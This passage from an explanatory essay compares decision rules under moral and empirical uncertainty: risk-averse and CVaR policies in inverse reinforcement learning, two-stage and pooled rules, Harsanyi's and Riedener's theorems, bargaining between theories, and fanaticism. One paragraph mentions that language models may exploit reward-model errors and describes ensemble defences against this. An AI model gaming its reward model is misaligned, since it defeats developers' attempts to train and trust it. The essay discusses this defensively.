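A successor, *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), extended the method to continuous states and actions. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) compared average-maximizing and CVaR-maximizing policies on 100 random grids where they knew the true reward function. They formed credences with ValueWalk, which is slow but accurate, and with their own method, QVIRL, an approximation that can handle larger problems. In the table, 0 is the return of a random policy and 100 is the return of the best policy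 under the true reward function. The last two columns use ValueWalk's credences throughout.

| Policy | True return | Average return | CVaR, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, maximizing the average | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, maximizing CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, maximizing the average | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, maximizing CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| Best policy under the true reward | 100 | 64.0 | −4.1 |

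With accurate credences, caution lowered the average return by 4.4 points and raised the CVaR by 2.2. With approximate credences, it lowered the average return by 16.8 points and raised the CVaR by only 0.7. Both improvements are smaller than the standard errors of 2 to 4 points. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that QVIRL estimates the extremes less accurately than the average. CVaR depends entirely on those extremes, and a person's credences in unlikely moral theories are probably even less reliable than a robot's credences in unlikely reward functions. The last row shows that a cautious agent can miss the policy that is in fact best, because that policy looked terrible in the worst 10% of cases.

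In one case, however, maximizing CVaR raised the true return from −22.2 to 36.7. The credences in that case came from an older method, AVRIL, and were badly overconfident. So caution may sometimes protect an agent whose credences are poor, though QVIRL's results show that it doesn't do so reliably.

Developers of language models face the problem of levels. They often train a reward model to predict which of two responses people will prefer, then train the language model to produce responses that score well. The language model may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. To prevent this, developers can train several reward models and use the lowest score. But the predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores does not change its predictions. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) points out that this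 makes the minimum and median of such scores "meaningless". The paper's remedy is to penalize a reward model when its scores for the two responses do not sum to roughly zero, and *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) includes the same penalty. This makes the minimum usable by placing each model's zero near the middle of its scores for a typical pair. That baseline is a convention, and a moral theory has no obvious counterpart to a typical pair.

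Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several of the rules developers use are related. They start with the exponential measure in the first table, which they derive by imagining an adversary who can shift credence towards the worse hypotheses but is penalised for moving far from the original credences. If β is very large, the penalty keeps the adversary from moving and the measure becomes the average. As β approaches zero, the measure becomes the worst case. At β = 1, for instance, Option A scores about −27.7.

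A common shortcut is to subtract the variance divided by 2β from the average. This is exact if the scores are normally distributed but can be badly wrong otherwise. A's variance is 144, so at β = 1 the shortcut gives 6 − 72 = −66, which is far worse than A's score on any hypothesis. Hahami and colleagues suggest CVaR for long-tailed distributions. They also explain that the minimum sometimes does worse than the average when there are few reward models or the models are too similar, because it uses only the lowest score, which may be one model's error.

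The same formulas also appear where no values are in doubt. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that applies CVaR to a language model's worst responses, as scored by a single reward model. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes applying a risk measure to uncertainty about an unfamiliar environment.

An alternative to pessimism is to vary the action instead of looking for a single compromise. In *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a system spreads its choices across the actions that are best on at least one reward function, in proportion to each function's weight. When only six, three or one of eight automated judges were correct, this method handled the errors better than pessimistic rules did. Spreading actions suits a system that answers many similar requests,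 but a government can have only one lockdown policy at a time.

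## Whether one attitude to risk should cover both

An agent who is unsure about both facts and values could apply one attitude to risk to both, or keep a separate one for moral errors. She could also add no caution of her own and follow her moral theories on how to treat risk.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, describe a donor, James, who can fund poverty relief or animal welfare. He knows what each charity will achieve, but not how much animal suffering matters compared with human poverty. Suppose he has equal credence in two theories. Giving his whole budget to poverty relief is worth 4 on the first theory and 0 on the second, while giving it all to animal welfare is worth 0 on the first and 4 on the second. Splitting it equally is worth 2 on both. We can add a research project that has an even chance of being worth 5 on both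 theories and is otherwise worth nothing. Both theories are risk-neutral, and they share a unit and a zero point.

### Three rules for one donor

If *a* is an option, *x* an outcome and *v* a theory's valuation, the three rules score the option as follows:

- MEC: Σ C(v) × v(a)
- Pooled rule: Σ a(x) × C(v) × f(v(x))
- Two-stage rule: Σ C(v) × f(v(a))

Here f is a concave function, such as the square root, that expresses James's own caution. Under the pooled rule, he applies f to the final value in every combination of outcome and theory. Under the two-stage rule, he first evaluates the option, including any factual risk, according to each theory, and then applies f only to the results.

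The table gives each option's certainty equivalent when f is the square root.

| Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | MEC | Pooled | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poverty relief | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal welfare | 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Split the budget | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Toss a coin between the causes | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Research project | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 2.5 |

The cautious rules give the same results for the first three options, which involve no factual risk, but different results for the other two. The coin toss gives James an even chance of achieving 4 or nothing, so it scores 1 under the pooled rule, the same as giving everything to one cause. But before the coin lands, the toss is worth 2 on each theory, so under the two-stage rule it is as good as splitting the budget.

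Dietrich and Jabarian point out that the same division arises for an agent who cares only about the worst case. The coin toss is worth 0 to her if she looks at the worst final value, but 2 if she looks at the lowest score that any theory gives the toss.

### Adding no caution

Under MEC, James chooses the research project, because it averages 2.5 across the two theories and every other option averages 2. He is indifferent among the others, and a small change in his credences would break the tie. If the project were unavailable and he became 51% confident in the first theory, he would give his whole budget to poverty relief under MEC, but about 52% of it under either cautious rule.

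Greaves and Cotton-Barratt observe anecdotally that many donors in James's position feel strongly drawn to splitting their budget. MEC can justify this if each cause has diminishing returns, so that the first half of the budget does more good than the second. James's causes don't have diminishing returns, so a supporter of MEC will say that he has no reason to split, because the numbers are supposed to measure how much each result matters. If achieving 4 is twice as good as achieving 2, counting it as less than twice as good is a mistake about value, even if it feels prudent.

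That reply is strong if the numbers have their own measure, but it assumes that a rational agent must be neutral about risk to value. MacAskill and colleagues don't insist on this. They defend MEC as the default, but they are committed to treating the two uncertainties alike, even if the correct rule for facts turns out to be cautious. That commitment is compatible with both the pooled rule and MEC.

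### One attitude over everything

The best case for pooling is that James may want to avoid his money achieving nothing, and hardly care whether that happens because a project failed or because the cause turned out to have no value. The pooled rule is also the only one of the three on which splitting the budget is better than tossing a coin for the whole sum. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who like to split their donations would be just as happy to toss a coin. If they are right, those people's intuitions fit the pooled rule better than a rule that is cautious only across theories.

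The drawback of the rule is that it requires James to turn down the research project. He prefers a sure 2 to an even chance of 5 or 0, although he is certain that one of the two theories is true and both rank the project above the sure 2. The theories agree completely about the project, so his caution about moral error doesn't affect this choice. He rejects the project because the rule makes him cautious about facts too.

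Whether this is a serious fault depends on what a moral theory covers. Someone might hold that morality determines how good outcomes are and that each person may decide how much risk to accept in pursuing them, much as Buchak allows. Then the theories assign values to 5 units and to nothing but don't rank gambles, so James doesn't go against either theory by choosing the sure 2. But many utilitarians think we ought to maximize expected welfare, and that a doctor who saves fewer patients on average because she dislikes risk has acted wrongly. If both of James's theories rank gambles this way, he is certain that the project is morally better than the sure 2 and rejects it anyway.

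### A separate attitude across theories

A supporter of the two-stage rule can agree with those utilitarians. If a moral theory covers factual risk, James should follow it there, and if the same act is right under all his theories, he should do it. But no theory covers the chance that it is false, so he needs his own attitude to that risk. He also has a reason to be cautious about it, because he will depend on the same few moral assumptions all his life, whereas his factual errors will tend to even out.

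A problem arises if he can't split his budget because each charity accepts only the full amount. Giving it all to either poverty relief or animals has a certainty equivalent of 1, and tossing a coin to choose between them has one of 2, so he tosses. Suppose the toss comes out for poverty relief. Before he sends the money, giving it to poverty relief is still worth 1 and tossing again is worth 2, so he wants to toss again, and he will want to after every toss.

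He would even pay to toss again. Once the coin has assigned his budget of B to one cause, his position has a certainty equivalent of B/4. If he pays a fee that leaves him with B′, a new toss has a certainty equivalent of B′/2, so he will accept any fee below half of B. If each extra toss takes a quarter of his current budget, a budget of 4 falls to 3 after one and to 2.25 after two, and neither cause gets anything until he stops.

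People sometimes have a good reason to toss a coin between options they consider equally good. Tossing for the only dose of a drug, for example, gives each patient a fair chance. But after a fair toss, fairness gives no reason to hold another, because the patient who lost has already had her chance. A moral theory, unlike a patient, has no claim to a fair chance. The two-stage agent likes the toss because it evens out expected value between theories, and the values become uneven again as soon as the coin lands.

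James could avoid the problem by resolving to abide by the first toss, or by having someone else toss the coin and send the money. If the budget is divisible, he could split it and have no reason to reconsider. But keeping the resolution would mean following a plan that is no longer best by his rule. He would never be in this position under the pooled rule if his caution took the form of a concave function, because the coin toss would then rank no better than either of its results.

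### Harsanyi's theorem

Each cautious rule has a drawback that the other avoids. Harsanyi's 1955 aggregation theorem explains why no cautious rule can avoid both, at least when the theories themselves satisfy expected utility theory.

Harsanyi was combining individuals' preferences into a ranking for society. He assumed that both each person's preferences and society's ranking satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. He also assumed a Pareto principle, on which society is indifferent between two options if everyone is, and ranks one option higher if it is better for some people and worse for nobody. He proved that society's utility for an option must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he needed little more than an assumption of impartiality to get from there to a form of utilitarianism. Replacing people with moral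 theories, and society's ranking with the agent's overall ranking, gives an argument for MEC.

James's options show how the proof works. If his overall ranking satisfies expected utility theory, the coin toss must score exactly halfway between poverty relief and animal welfare, since it has an even chance of leading to each. If he also respects unanimity, he must be indifferent between the toss and splitting the budget, since both have a value of 2 on each theory. Splitting the budget must therefore also score exactly halfway, so he can't give it extra credit for being safe.

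The same reasoning applies to every pair of options and every probability, so the overall score of an average must always be the average of the overall scores. Since the overall score can depend only on the theories' scores, it must be a weighted sum of them, possibly plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

| | Satisfies expected utility theory | Respects unanimous theories |
|---|---|---|
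| MEC | Yes | Yes |
| Pooled rule with square root | Yes | No |
| Two-stage rule with square root | No | Yes |

Under the pooled rule, James ranks the split above the toss although both theories value them equally, which violates unanimity. The two-stage rule violates the independence axiom, because under it he ranks the toss above both of its possible results. A pooled rule that uses Buchak's p² instead of a concave function can violate both unanimity and independence.

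The pooled rule shows that expected utility theory doesn't by itself require neutrality about value. It rules out James's added caution only when combined with a requirement to respect the unanimous judgments of theories that are neutral about risk.

### Riedener's axioms

In *Uncertain Values*, Riedener (2021) develops an argument of this kind for uncertainty about which theory of moral value is true. He assumes that each theory's ranking, and the overall ranking that takes both kinds of uncertainty into account, satisfy four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern: transitivity, completeness, independence and continuity. He derives MEC, in the form of expected value maximization, from these assumptions and a Pareto condition.

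Riedener differs from Harsanyi in where the weights come from. In Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, the weights are just coefficients, and nothing identifies them with probabilities. Riedener's overall ranking covers prospects that assign a probability to every pair of a theory and an outcome, so he can separate how probable a theory is from how much is at stake on it. The ranking itself determines how the theories' units and levels compare.

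To do this, Riedener has to rank some prospects that nobody will ever face. In one of his examples, a trustworthy demon who knows which theory is true has built a button that benefits an animal if all welfare matters and a human if only human welfare does. He must also compare acts performed under different credences, such as helping an animal when one is certain that animals matter and helping it when one is certain that they don't. He replies that such prospects are at least conceivable, so a theory that couldn't rank them would be incomplete. This answers the charge of incoherence, but someone who doubts that there are facts about how moral theories compare may also doubt that there are facts about how to rank pressing the demon's button.

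Riedener uses an example without ties to show that the independence axiom excludes a two-stage rule. One option is worth 0 on the first theory and 31 on the second, and another is worth 30 on the first and 0 on the second. If the two theories are equally credible and the rule averages the square roots of an option's expected values on them, the first option scores about 2.8 and the second slightly less. By independence, the first option should then be better than a coin toss between the two. But the toss has an expected value of 15 on the first theory and 15.5 on the second, so it scores about 3.9, more than either option. Riedener thinks the axiom has strong intuitive appeal, because it requires only that replacing part of a lottery with something better improves the lottery. He admits that one could instead take the example as evidence against the axiom, as many people do with Allais's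 choices.

The argument rules out much more than these two cautious rules. Someone might suggest that a morally uncertain person should act virtuously, being neither reckless nor too anxious. Riedener's theorem doesn't show that this is wrong, but anyone who thinks that acting virtuously differs from following MEC has to say which axiom virtuous people violate.

### Utility and value again

Harsanyi's theorem yields a weighted sum of utilities, but as Sen objected, these utilities may not measure value. Riedener thinks a claim such as "saving Edward is 3.7 times as good as saving Charlotte" has no definite meaning until we choose one, so he stipulates that two differences in value are equal if they count equally when we weigh prospects. On this definition, a theory that satisfies the axioms can't be averse to risk in the value it assigns to outcomes. He acknowledges that we could choose a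 different definition, for example by comparing differences in value that come at different times.

Suppose instead that we measure value independently, by counting lives, and that both of James's theories build in the caution about lives that the square root describes. The research project then scores ½ × √5 ≈ 1.12 on each theory, and a sure 2 scores √2 ≈ 1.41. Both theories now rank the sure 2 higher, as the pooled rule does. The pooled score is a weighted sum of the theories' utilities, so it satisfies all of Harsanyi's assumptions. The pooled rule overrides the theories' shared ranking only when James is more or less cautious about facts than the theories are.

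The two-stage formula can also be read as MEC under another description. Dietrich and Jabarian describe a variant of Harsanyi's impartial observer theorem, published by the economist Simon Grant and colleagues in 2010. The observer in this variant transforms each person's expected utility before adding, just as James applies the square root to each theory's score. Dietrich and Jabarian point out that the transformed numbers might be the correct measure of how well off each person is, in which case the observer is adding up values. In the same way, if the square root of a theory's score measured what an option is really worth on that theory, the two-stage rule would be MEC. To count as having a separate attitude to moral risk, James needs a measure of value that he can defend without referring to that attitude.

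One can also reject the assumption that the moral theories satisfy expected utility theory. A theory that uses Buchak's formula for factual risk does not, so Harsanyi's theorem does not apply to an agent who takes that theory seriously. Uncertainty about how risk-averse morality requires an agent to be is also central to a dispute over the counterexample to MEC in *Against Moral Hedging* (Nissan-Rozen 2015). MacAskill and colleagues read the counterexample as an argument that nobody can plausibly take moral and factual uncertainty into account at the same time. They reply that it relies on a dominance principle that someone with this uncertainty should not find plausible.

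### When caution counts twice

So far the theories have been neutral about risk, and only James has been cautious. If the theories are cautious too, applying caution again across them may penalize the same risk twice. Suppose an option is certain to be worth 1 on one theory and has an even chance of being worth 1 or 0 on another, and the agent has equal credence in each. The agent and the second theory both use the formula r(p) = p².

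If she pools everything, the option has a 3/4 chance of being worth 1 and a 1/4 chance of being worth 0, so its score is (3/4)² = 0.5625. If she nests one calculation inside the other, she first scores the option at 1 on the first theory and (1/2)² = 0.25 on the second. She then applies the formula again to an even chance of 1 or 0.25:

0.25 + (1/2)² × 0.75 = 0.4375

The plain average is 0.75, so nesting lowers the option's value by 0.3125, while pooling lowers it by 0.1875. Applying caution under the second theory reduces the option's score there from 0.5 to 0.25, which puts the two theories' scores further apart than their average values. The agent then penalizes the option for that wider gap.

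With square-root utility, the two methods agree. Pooling gives an expected utility of 0.75 and a certainty equivalent of 0.5625. Nesting gives the second theory a certainty equivalent of 0.25, whose square root is 0.5. Averaging this with the first theory's 1 gives 0.75 again, and so the same certainty equivalent. Under expected utility theory, calculating in stages never changes the result if the agent uses the same utility function at both stages, because an average of averages is the overall average.

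It would be wrong to conclude that nesting with p² is always harsher. Suppose an option is certain to be worth 1 on one theory and has an even chance of being worth 4 or 0 on the other. The second theory also scores it at 0 + (1/2)² × 4 = 1. The theories' scores match, so nesting adds no further penalty and the result is 1. If the agent pools, she has a 3/4 chance of at least 1 and a 1/4 chance of 4, which gives

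(3/4)² × 1 + (1/4)² × 3 = 0.75

Here pooling gives the option a lower value than the other method does. It also conflicts with the theories, which all imply that the option is exactly as good as a sure 1. With the square root, both methods give 1.

| Option | Pooled, p² | Nested, p² | Either method, square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 1, or even chance of 1 or 0 | 0.5625 | 0.4375 | 0.5625 |
| Sure 1, or even chance of 4 or 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |

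An agent can also accidentally count caution twice if the utilities she takes from her theories already include it. Suppose she finds two theories equally likely. Both set utility equal to the square root of the number of lives saved, but only one counts chimpanzees' lives. Saving 16 chimpanzees then has a utility of 4 on one theory and 0 on the other. The average is 2, the utility of saving 4 lives for certain. Using the theories' utilities has already made her cautious about moral error, since the average number of lives that count is 8. If she mistakes the utilities for values and applies the square root again, she gets ½ × √4 = 1, the utility of saving one life.

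An agent who wants a two-stage rule therefore has to know what each theory's numbers represent. If they measure only the value of outcomes, she can apply the attitude to risk that the theory prescribes to uncertainty about the facts, and her own to uncertainty about which theory is right. If they are utilities that the theory uses to evaluate gambles, she can't tell how cautious she is being unless she converts each theory's verdict back into a sure amount of value before adding her own caution.

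### Bargaining between theories

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt study a two-stage rule that needs no exchange rate between theories. The published version of their paper, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), starts from a suggestion by Nick Bostrom and others that we treat moral theories like delegates in a parliament. The rule comes from John Nash's solution to bargaining problems, in which two people can gain by cooperating but disagree about how. For each option, Nash's solution multiplies the two people's gains over what each would get without a deal, and it picks the option with the largest product.

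Greaves and Cotton-Barratt replace people with theories and use credences as exponents, so that more credible theories have more influence. If d(v) is the value on theory *v* of a reference point that they call the disagreement point, the agent maximizes the product of

(v(a) − d(v))^C(v)

over all the theories. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which doesn't change the ranking:

Σ C(v) × log(v(a) − d(v))

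This is a two-stage rule with a logarithm in place of the square root. The rule takes the logarithm of each theory's expected value, so it applies no extra penalty to factual risk within a theory.

In their illustration, an agent has equal credence in two theories and considers two states of the world equally likely. Option A is worth 2 on the first theory and 1 on the second in one state, and these values are reversed in the other state. Option B is worth 2 on the first theory and 1 on the second in both states. Either option gives her an even chance of getting 2 or 1, so they tie under the pooled rule and under MEC. But A has an expected value of 1.5 on each theory, while B is worth 2 on one and 1 on the other. With a disagreement point of zero, the products are 1.5 for A and about 1.41 for B, so bargaining favors A.

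If an agent doubles all the numbers on one theory, every product changes by the same factor and the ranking stays the same. If she adds a constant to a theory's numbers, its disagreement value rises by the same amount, so the constant cancels. She therefore needs neither unit nor level comparability. Dividing one theory into two identical copies also makes no difference, so the rule avoids the problem that Tracy's 98 similar theories posed for My Favorite Theory.

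The result depends instead on the disagreement point, and it isn't clear what that should be. Two people who fail to reach a deal are left with some actual state of affairs, but moral theories have no equivalent. The candidates Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider are doing nothing, the lowest score available on each theory, and a lottery that selects each theory's favorite option with a probability equal to the agent's credence in that theory.

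The choice can matter a lot. They describe a grant-maker, Abdullah, who is unsure whether all sentient creatures count morally or only humans do. He has three reasonable applications and a fourth that proposes injecting rats with randomly selected chemicals in the hope of learning about migraine. Suppose he gives the two views equal credence and uses the lowest available scores as his disagreement point.

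| Application | All sentient creatures | Only humans | Product without the rat study | Product with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 10 | 10 | 0 | 24.5 |
| Vegan leaflets | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disease eradication | 15 | 9 | 6.7 | 24.2 |
| Rat study | −50 | 0 | – | 0 |

If the rat study is not an option, he should fund disease eradication. Adding it lowers the lowest score on the first view from 10 to −50, and he should then fund cash transfers, although he would never consider funding the rat study. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt avoid this by setting the disagreement point without options that are worse than an alternative on some theory and better on none. This works here, but it is a further choice that the bargaining model doesn't explain.

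With lowest scores as the disagreement point, James gives each cause a share of his budget equal to his credence in the theory that favors it. If he is 70% confident in the first theory, poverty relief gets 70%. But under this rule, it is just as good to toss a weighted coin that has a 70% chance of sending the whole budget to poverty relief. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard this as a defect, since the coin doesn't give donors the security that made splitting attractive. They mention the possible defense that if enough donors toss a coin, the causes end up with roughly the same shares as if everyone had split. They reply that this treats moral uncertainty as a problem of coordinating many donors, whereas we should first work out what one person ought to do.

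The result of the rule also depends on how we divide up a person's decisions. In another of their examples, Jenny can kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in two theories. On a utilitarian theory, killing is slightly better than letting two die, and the donation matters much more. On a commonsense theory, helping the homeless is slightly better, and not killing matters much more. If she considers the two choices separately, then under bargaining she should toss a coin for each, including the choice of whether to kill. If she considers them together, then under bargaining she should let the two die and fund work on extinction risk, a combination that scores 9 on both theories, where the best available score is 10.

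Maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) recommends the same combination whether the agent considers the issues together or separately, as long as both theories treat the issues as separate. Bargaining gives the sensible answer only if she considers enough of her choices at once, and nobody can consider all of them together. In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of MEC. Their objection about coin tosses also applies to the square-root rule, so it weakens the case for separate caution in general.

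### Is moral doubt like ambiguity?

Economists have reasons to use two-stage rules even when no moral question is involved. *What is Risk Aversion?* compares two coins, one that you know is fair and one that has either two heads or two tails. You have no idea which. You are probably equally confident that each coin will land heads, but many people would pay less for a bet on the second. This preference for known odds over unknown ones is called ambiguity aversion, and orthodox expected utility theory can't account for it.

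In 2005 the economists Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published what they called a smooth model of ambiguity. The agent has several hypotheses about the probabilities and a degree of belief in each. She works out a bet's expected utility on every hypothesis, applies a function φ to the results and averages them:

Σ μ(p) × φ(EU on p)

where μ(p) is her belief in the probability hypothesis p. If φ is a straight line, the formula is ordinary expected utility. If it is concave, she is averse to ambiguity, and she may still be neutral about known risks.

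Suppose she values dollars at face value and φ is the square root. A bet that pays $10 if the first coin lands heads has an expected value of $5 on her only hypothesis about it, so it is worth $5 to her. The same bet on the second coin has an expected value of $10 if the coin has two heads and $0 if it has two tails. The average of the square roots is ½ × √10 ≈ 1.58, and squaring this gives the bet's worth to her, $2.50. James's two-stage rule has the same form, with moral theories in place of hypotheses about the coin.

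The resemblance goes beyond the formula. In a hundred bets on heads, you will probably win about half with the first coin, but all or none with the second. Like the second coin, the true moral theory stays the same from one choice to the next. An agent who dislikes ambiguity because her errors would all go in one direction can dislike moral risk for the same reason.

But the hypotheses about the coin differ only in how likely you are to win $10. The value of $10 is the same under each, so the function φ applies to amounts on a single scale. Moral theories can assign different values to the same results, even when the probabilities are the same under every theory. Before James can apply φ to them, he needs the shared unit and zero that were assumed in his example.

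The ambiguity model also has the coin-tossing problem. Suppose you can bet on heads or on tails with the second coin, and you let a toss of the first coin decide which. Before the first toss, you have an even chance of winning whichever kind of coin the second one is, so the arrangement is worth $5. Once the first coin has landed, you have an ordinary bet on the second, worth $2.50, so you would like to toss the first coin again. The precedent from economics therefore doesn't show that James's repeated tossing is reasonable.

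Philosophers also disagree about whether ambiguity aversion belongs in ethics. Thomas Rowe and Alex Voorhoeve have proposed pluralist egalitarianism, a theory for moral choices under severe uncertainty. In *The Moral Burden of Ambiguity Aversion*, Jabarian (2020) applies the theory to health policy and tests it on a two-stage version of Daniel Ellsberg's choices between known and unknown odds. Jabarian argues that an agent who follows the theory would act wrongly, both morally and rationally, whether the agent makes the choices together or one after another.

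Even if ambiguity aversion is reasonable, it supports distinguishing well-founded from poorly founded probabilities, whereas James's rule distinguishes facts from values. If he used his rule to decide whether to bet his budget on the second coin, each theory would average over the coin's faces, because they are a factual matter, and value the bet as though the coin were fair. The rule would add no caution in the case that motivates the ambiguity model. Someone who wants to be more cautious where probabilities are poorly founded should be more cautious about an unfamiliar disease than about a moral question she has good reason to be nearly certain about.

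## Tiny credences in theories with enormous stakes

James, the donor, divides his credence evenly between two theories. Most people also have a little credence in many views they reject, and some of those views imply that far more is at stake than the views they accept do. If people average over theories, such a view can determine what they do. An unlikely outcome can do the same if it would be good or bad enough. We can therefore test whether the two kinds of uncertainty are alike by checking whether a remedy that works for unlikely outcomes also works for unlikely theories.

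Philosophers call a decision rule fanatical if, for any sure good and any probability above zero, it ranks that probability of some large enough finite good above the sure good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes a matching condition for harms, on which a sure harm is preferable to a tiny probability of some much greater harm. Maximizing expected value is fanatical if value has no upper or lower limit. In Nick Bostrom's example, Pascal's Mugging, a mugger promises his victim an astronomical amount of value in return for her wallet. She hardly believes him, but he can always promise more. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2019) takes a more realistic case from Bostrom, about human extinction. If there is a 1% chance that the future could contain 10^52 lives, then reducing the risk of extinction by one part in 10^20 is worth 10^30 lives on average.

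### An absolute ban on lying

In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Doug can save ten people by telling a lie that mildly harms someone else. He has 99% credence in utilitarianism, on which lying is better than refraining by 9.99 units, and 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying whatever the consequences. The most natural way to represent this ban is to give lying a value of minus infinity. Any credence in absolutism above zero then makes the expected value of lying minus infinity too, so maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) requires Doug to let the ten people die.

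A real person in Doug's position should also have some credence in a theory that absolutely forbids letting them die. Each option then has some chance of being infinitely wrong and, by the same reasoning, some chance of being infinitely right, so its average is undefined and MEC recommends nothing. The philosopher Jacob Ross suggested that we could either accept what fanatical theories recommend or give them zero or infinitesimal credence. MacAskill and colleagues reject both suggestions. If Doug had zero credence in absolutism, no evidence could change his mind, but he should surely take it more seriously if all his intellectual peers came to accept it after long reflection.

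Their main reply is that the same problem arises under empirical uncertainty. We shouldn't give zero credence to the existence of an infinitely good heaven that only churchgoers can enter, so expected value theory faces the problem there too. They know of no fully satisfactory solution, but they believe the best solution for empirical uncertainty is likely to be the best for moral uncertainty as well.

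They also offer a reply that applies only to theories. Doug could match the two theories at the wrongness of a lie instead of at the value of a life. In their example, lying scores −1 on absolutism and +99 on utilitarianism, and absolutism uses the lives saved only to break ties. Doug should lie if his credence in this version of utilitarianism is at least 1/99 of his credence in absolutism. This gives the sensible answer, but only by setting one theory with infinite stakes against another. Even if Doug had over 90% credence in the ordinary version of utilitarianism, that version would only break ties.

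Better arithmetic for infinity doesn't solve the problem either. Eddy Keming Chen and Daniel Rubio propose using surreal numbers, which include infinite quantities that we can subtract and compare. This defines the averages, but as Baker points out, a small fraction of an infinite quantity is still larger than any finite quantity.

### Limits on value and on small probabilities

Baker tests the claim about shared solutions by taking the remedies that decision theorists have proposed for uncertainty about facts and applying them to uncertainty about moral theories. His simplest example has only finite stakes.

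| | Moderate theory (credence 0.99999) | Extreme theory (credence 0.00001) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate option | 10 | 5 | about 10 |
| Extreme option | 5 | 1,000,000 | about 15 |

MEC favors the extreme option, although the agent is almost certain that the other one is better.

Some decision theorists, including Vann McGee, Jeffrey Russell and Yoaav Isaacs, argue that a rational person's utilities must have an upper and a lower bound. This is plausible for money, since someone who prefers a sure $1 million to a 10^−100 chance of a blank check for any finite amount doesn't seem irrational. But under MEC, the agent takes her numbers from moral theories, and some of these put no bound on value. On total utilitarianism, each additional happy person adds as much value as the last. She could replace it with a similar theory that has a ceiling, but she would still have some credence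 in the original, and one credible theory without a bound is enough to bring the problem back.

One could reply that the numbers a theory assigns are just the utilities it would be fitting for an agent to have, so if rational utilities are bounded, those numbers must be too. Baker answers that nobody can be certain that rational utilities are bounded. It seems permissible, for instance, to value each extra happy day of life as much as the one before.

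Risk weighting helps only when the stakes are below some limit. With r(p) = p², the extreme option in the table scores about 5.0001 and the moderate one almost 10. But if we raise the extreme theory's 1,000,000 to more than about 50 billion, the extreme option wins again. Any risk function that gives some weight to every probability above zero has such a limit, whether the probabilities are of theories or of outcomes.

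The agent could instead ignore probabilities below some threshold. Isaacs objects that she would then treat a gamble that almost certainly yields a penny, but has a tiny probability of doom, as a sure penny. Which possibilities she ignores also depends on how she divides them up. Tracy, who has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 similar rivals, would ignore all the rivals if her threshold were 1.5%.

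A further objection to ignoring tiny probabilities is stronger for facts than for theories. Someone who ignores a one-in-a-million risk on a million independent occasions accepts a 63% chance that the harm will happen at least once. A moral theory with a credence of one in a million is no more likely to be true on the last occasion than on the first, although if it is true, someone who ignores it each time will have acted wrongly every time.

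### Doubts about the right attitude to risk

The remedy Baker finds most plausible is to keep the theories' numbers and bound the utility the agent derives from them. His example converts a choiceworthiness of x into a utility of 100 × tanh(x/100), which is close to x when x is small and levels off at 100 for large positive values and at −100 for large negative ones. With this function, the moderate option in the table has an expected utility of about 9.97 and the extreme one about 5, so the moderate option now ranks higher. It would still rank higher if the extreme theory's stakes were infinite.

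The bound can also hide differences in stakes that ought to matter:

| | Theory 1 (credence 0.49) | Theory 2 (credence 0.51) | Average choiceworthiness | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000 | 0 | 49,000 | 49 |
| B | 0 | 10,000 | 5,100 | 51 |

The bounded rule favors B, even though the stakes are ten times as high on theory 1 and the two credences are nearly equal. The rule also makes the agent reckless about harms. The agent would prefer a 99% chance of −1,000,000 and a 1% chance of 0 to a sure −1,000, because the first has a utility of −99 and the second almost −100. Similar cases would arise near any higher bound. These faults are no worse for theories than for outcomes, so they don't count against treating the two alike.

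Baker raises another objection, which he thinks applies only to moral uncertainty. An agent who takes her moral doubts seriously should also doubt whether, and how much, to be averse to risk when pursuing choiceworthiness. In the first table, the extreme option scores 15 under MEC and 5 under the bounded rule, while the moderate option scores 10 and 9.97. Suppose she treats these scores as comparable and averages them by her credence in each rule. She will then choose the extreme option if her credence in MEC is above about 50%. If we raise the extreme theory's 1,000,000 to a billion, the extreme option's score rises to about 10,005 under MEC and hardly changes under the bounded rule. A credence in MEC of about one in 2,000 is then enough for her to choose the extreme option, and if the stakes are infinite, any credence above zero is enough.

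Baker leaves open whether she has to average in this way. He argues that we have no accepted theory of how to resolve such doubts, and that anyone who recommends the bounded rule is assuming that she should ignore MEC even where MEC implies that far more is at stake. Jabarian's proposal for agents who are undecided about risk doesn't help, because it averages over attitudes to risk, and a little credence in a risk-neutral valuation with unbounded values makes it fanatical again.

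As with the regress, Jill can have these doubts too, so the problem extends beyond moral choices. Defenders of MEC could reply that the correct decision rule applies whatever she believes, but they reject the same reply about moral theories. Baker mentions this combination, externalism about decision theory but not about morality, as a possible solution and leaves it for others to develop. Its defenders would have to explain why people need guidance that fits their moral doubts but not guidance that fits their doubts about risk.

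### Inflated copies of theories

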